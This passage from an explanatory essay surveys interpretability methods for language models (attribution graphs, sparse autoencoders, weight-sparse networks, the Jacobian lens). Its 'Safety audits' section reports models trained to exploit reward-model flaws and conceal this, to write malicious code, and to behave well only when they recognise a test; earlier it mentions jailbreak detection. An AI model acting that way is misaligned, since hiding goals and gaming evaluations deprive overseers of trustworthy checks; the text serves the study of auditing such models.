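A rhyming couplet provided a better test of whether the method can reveal something unexpected. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model finished the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This method led the researchers to correct their first guess, whereas Jonas and Kording's methods had failed to recover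 a known explanation. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan ahead, or the replacement may have missed the features.

To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one path to estimate the size of the answer and another to work out that 6 + 9 ends in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91. The two-path account therefore correctly predicts which part of the answer changes, but not always the new digit. The paths look unlike the Clock, although Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs of a Clock-like method in the way language models represent numbers.

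### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from this quarter, and even in those cases the team says it found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic also says that understanding the result for a short prompt takes a few hours of human effort.

The most serious gap is attention. The graphs copy the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so they show what information moved from one token to another but not why. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name had appeared earlier, but not that the model picked it because it had followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B"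 back to the letter B in the question but not to the correct year beside it.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a way to fill this gap. Its method looks for the signals that cause one token to attend to another, and needs only a single run of the original model, without a replacement model.

Error nodes also limit what the method can explain. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for harmful software, written with scrambled capitalization and spelling, that Haiku refused. Almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. This failure matters because people who want to misuse a model often write unusual prompts on purpose.

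The team also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. One feature's calculated influence on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But when the team made the same change in the replacement model and the original model, the results were fairly similar one layer later and diverged more with every layer after that, so a short chain of steps in a graph is more trustworthy than a long one.

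Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since reproduced and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. The graphs are therefore less likely to depend on something peculiar to Anthropic's models, but the gaps result from the method itself.

### Comparison with a simplified brain model

Like the two-population model of the cortex, a replacement model gives people something simpler to reason with than the original. Theorists chose the quantities in the two-population model's equations in advance and knew what each one meant. A replacement model learns its features during training, and researchers have to work out afterwards what they stand for. In this respect it is more like the artificial network that Wang and colleagues trained to predict the responses of a mouse's visual cortex.

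The two kinds of model also simplify in different ways. The equations describe only two populations, and they cover every level of light an experimenter might use. The replacement model for Haiku has millions of features and is manageable only because few are active at once, and each new prompt needs its own graph.

However, checking a graph is much easier, because Lindsey and colleagues could test theirs in Haiku, without the specially bred mice, light and drugs that Sanzeni and colleagues needed.

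### Disappointment with sparse autoencoders

The replacement model grew out of a simpler tool, the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations x at one place in a network as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ f₁ · d₁ + f₂ · d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that should stand for one concept, and each f shows how strongly that concept is present. Nearly all the f values are zero for any given token. Many researchers hoped these directions would be the concepts a network really uses.

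In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders were useful for a practical task: detecting harmful requests to a language model, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks to get around its safety training. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. An ordinary probe that used all the activations was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half of this gap.

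The autoencoder had apparently lost some of the relevant information, since an ordinary probe also did worse on the reconstructed activations than on the originals. The features did help the team notice that harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in formatting, but the team thought they could have found this flaw without the features.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion on other probing tasks. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising results kept disappearing once they compared the autoencoder with a simple but strong method.

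These results concern detection rather than explanation. A probe can identify a harmful request without showing how the model recognises one, so it can't replace a graph. A result from February 2026 is more damaging for explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real networks may be organised differently from this data. But an explanation built from features is unreliable if most of the features don't correspond to anything the network uses, so it is very important that Lindsey and colleagues tested theirs in the original model.

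Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. They doubted that a network has one true set of concepts, and argued that an imperfect tool is worthwhile if it helps with a practical need, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. They planned to compare models before and after further training, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason in writing before they answer. They still expected autoencoders to help investigate puzzling failures.

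### Networks trained to be sparse

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), forcing most of the weights to zero during training so that each unit had only a few connections. The researchers then gave the network simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, and for each task removed the parts that weren't needed.

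On average, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. The team also did the reverse, removing only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. A circuit that passes both tests is both sufficient and necessary for the task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found a clear role for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse networks. The same wasn't true of ordinary networks, where one weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways.

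Sparse networks are small and far less capable than commercial language models, so explaining one doesn't explain Claude or ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers propose to connect the two with "bridges", which translate the activations of an ordinary network into those of a sparse one and back. They train the sparse network and the bridges together, so that a mixture of layers from both networks still predicts text well. The sparse network is then another kind of replacement model, and researchers have to check that it produces its answers the same way the original does.

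### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that makes no attempt to trace every step. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. They calculate how a small change in the activations h at a given layer would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at every later one. They then average the result over a thousand texts:

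J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in h)

Multiplying J by the activations, and then by the weights that turn the final layer into words, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The team calls this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for J. Averaging across texts is meant to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the word's use in one sentence. If a change raises the score for "spider" by 0.4 in one text and by 0 in another, the lens uses the average, 0.2.

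When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it simply counted to five. Meanwhile, the lens picked out words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts", which appeared nowhere in the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that a few such words can describe. They compare it to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that we are conscious of the small share of information that the brain makes available to many of its processes at once. Anthropic explains that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. When the team blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning.

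This is a claim about how language models work in general, which a graph of one prompt can't provide. But the lens identifies concepts without showing how the model computes them or what it does with them next. It works only for concepts that fit in a single token, except in some extensions, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It also misses most of what the model does, since grammar and simple facts don't depend on the J-space.

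Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses the company invited from outside experts. One of these experts is Stanislas Dehaene, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the workspace theory and whose cognition division the Human Brain Project removed in 2014. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey while Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to this exchange. Their commentary is therefore closer to a careful review than to an independent test. Hugging Face's *J-Space* provides a small outside check by reproducing an example on an openly available model. It adds that the work doesn't show whether Claude has experiences, a question on which Gurnee and colleagues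 take no position.

### Safety audits

Developers would most like to use these methods to check, before releasing a model, whether it has aims that don't appear in its answers. Lindsey and colleagues tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. The model was trained on text describing supposed flaws in the program that scores answers during training, such as giving higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. It learned to exploit these flaws, including some it had never been trained to exploit, and to conceal this when asked.

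The team found a feature that represented these flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. When the team suppressed this and related features just before the extra verse, the model's probability of starting the verse fell from about 48% to 12%. In a conversation about law schools, the model abruptly told the user to call the emergency services in 42% of its answers and to vote in 56%. Suppression reduced these figures to 6% and zero.

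The goal clearly works through these features, but the researchers knew the goal before they started. They also found that the model's habit of recommending chocolate, even in soup, depended mainly on other paths. A real audit would be harder because the auditors would not know in advance which features to look for.

The Jacobian lens is better suited to such a search because it produces a list of words without researchers having to guess beforehand what to look for. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". It also included "fake" and "fictional" when a model seemed to recognise that it was in a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in situations where it had previously behaved well.

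Developers can partly address the problem of an AI that behaves well only during tests by removing its internal representation of being tested, instead of trying to make the test indistinguishable from real use. If the AI then behaves badly, the removal itself may have disturbed the network. Developers would have to compare the result with the effect of removing unrelated representations of similar strength before concluding that the AI already tended to behave badly.

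An auditor who finds a suspicious word has something to test, but finding none is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because these methods all miss most of what the model computes. Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-space to improve a model's behaviour. They trained it to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and it then behaved better even when nobody interrupted. Developers who train a model this way should be careful about auditing it with the same lens, since the training fills the J-space with words such as "honest" and "integrity".

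### Single behaviours, general mechanisms and whole models

Most explanations of large language models so far cover a single behaviour on a single prompt. Simple arithmetic is one of the few exceptions. Ameisen and colleagues examined Haiku's features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the connections between these features made sense, and together they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. For example, the features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both promote answers that end in 5. This mechanism is general because it also applies to sums that nobody has traced individually.

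The same approach worked badly for most other subjects. The replacement's weights connect millions of features, including many that are never active together, so a strong connection between two features may have no effect on what the model does. Arithmetic avoids much of this difficulty because researchers can try every input and see when each feature is active. Even so, they mislabelled several arithmetic features when they judged them only from ordinary texts. Researchers can't list every request a model ought to refuse, so such errors would be much harder to notice when studying refusals.

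A better imitation can also make general mechanisms harder to find. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active in all of them. They found none, because each feature responded only in certain contexts, and features became more specific as the replacement grew. A larger replacement leaves less of the model unexplained, but researchers then have to work out which of its many narrow features belong together.

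Researchers have explained nearly everything a network does only for networks as small as the one Nanda and colleagues studied. That network performs one task, and all its possible inputs can be listed, so they could check their explanation against every answer it gives. Nobody has a comparable explanation of a whole language model, and tracing more prompts won't produce one unless researchers can also predict which mechanisms the model will use on a prompt they haven't traced.
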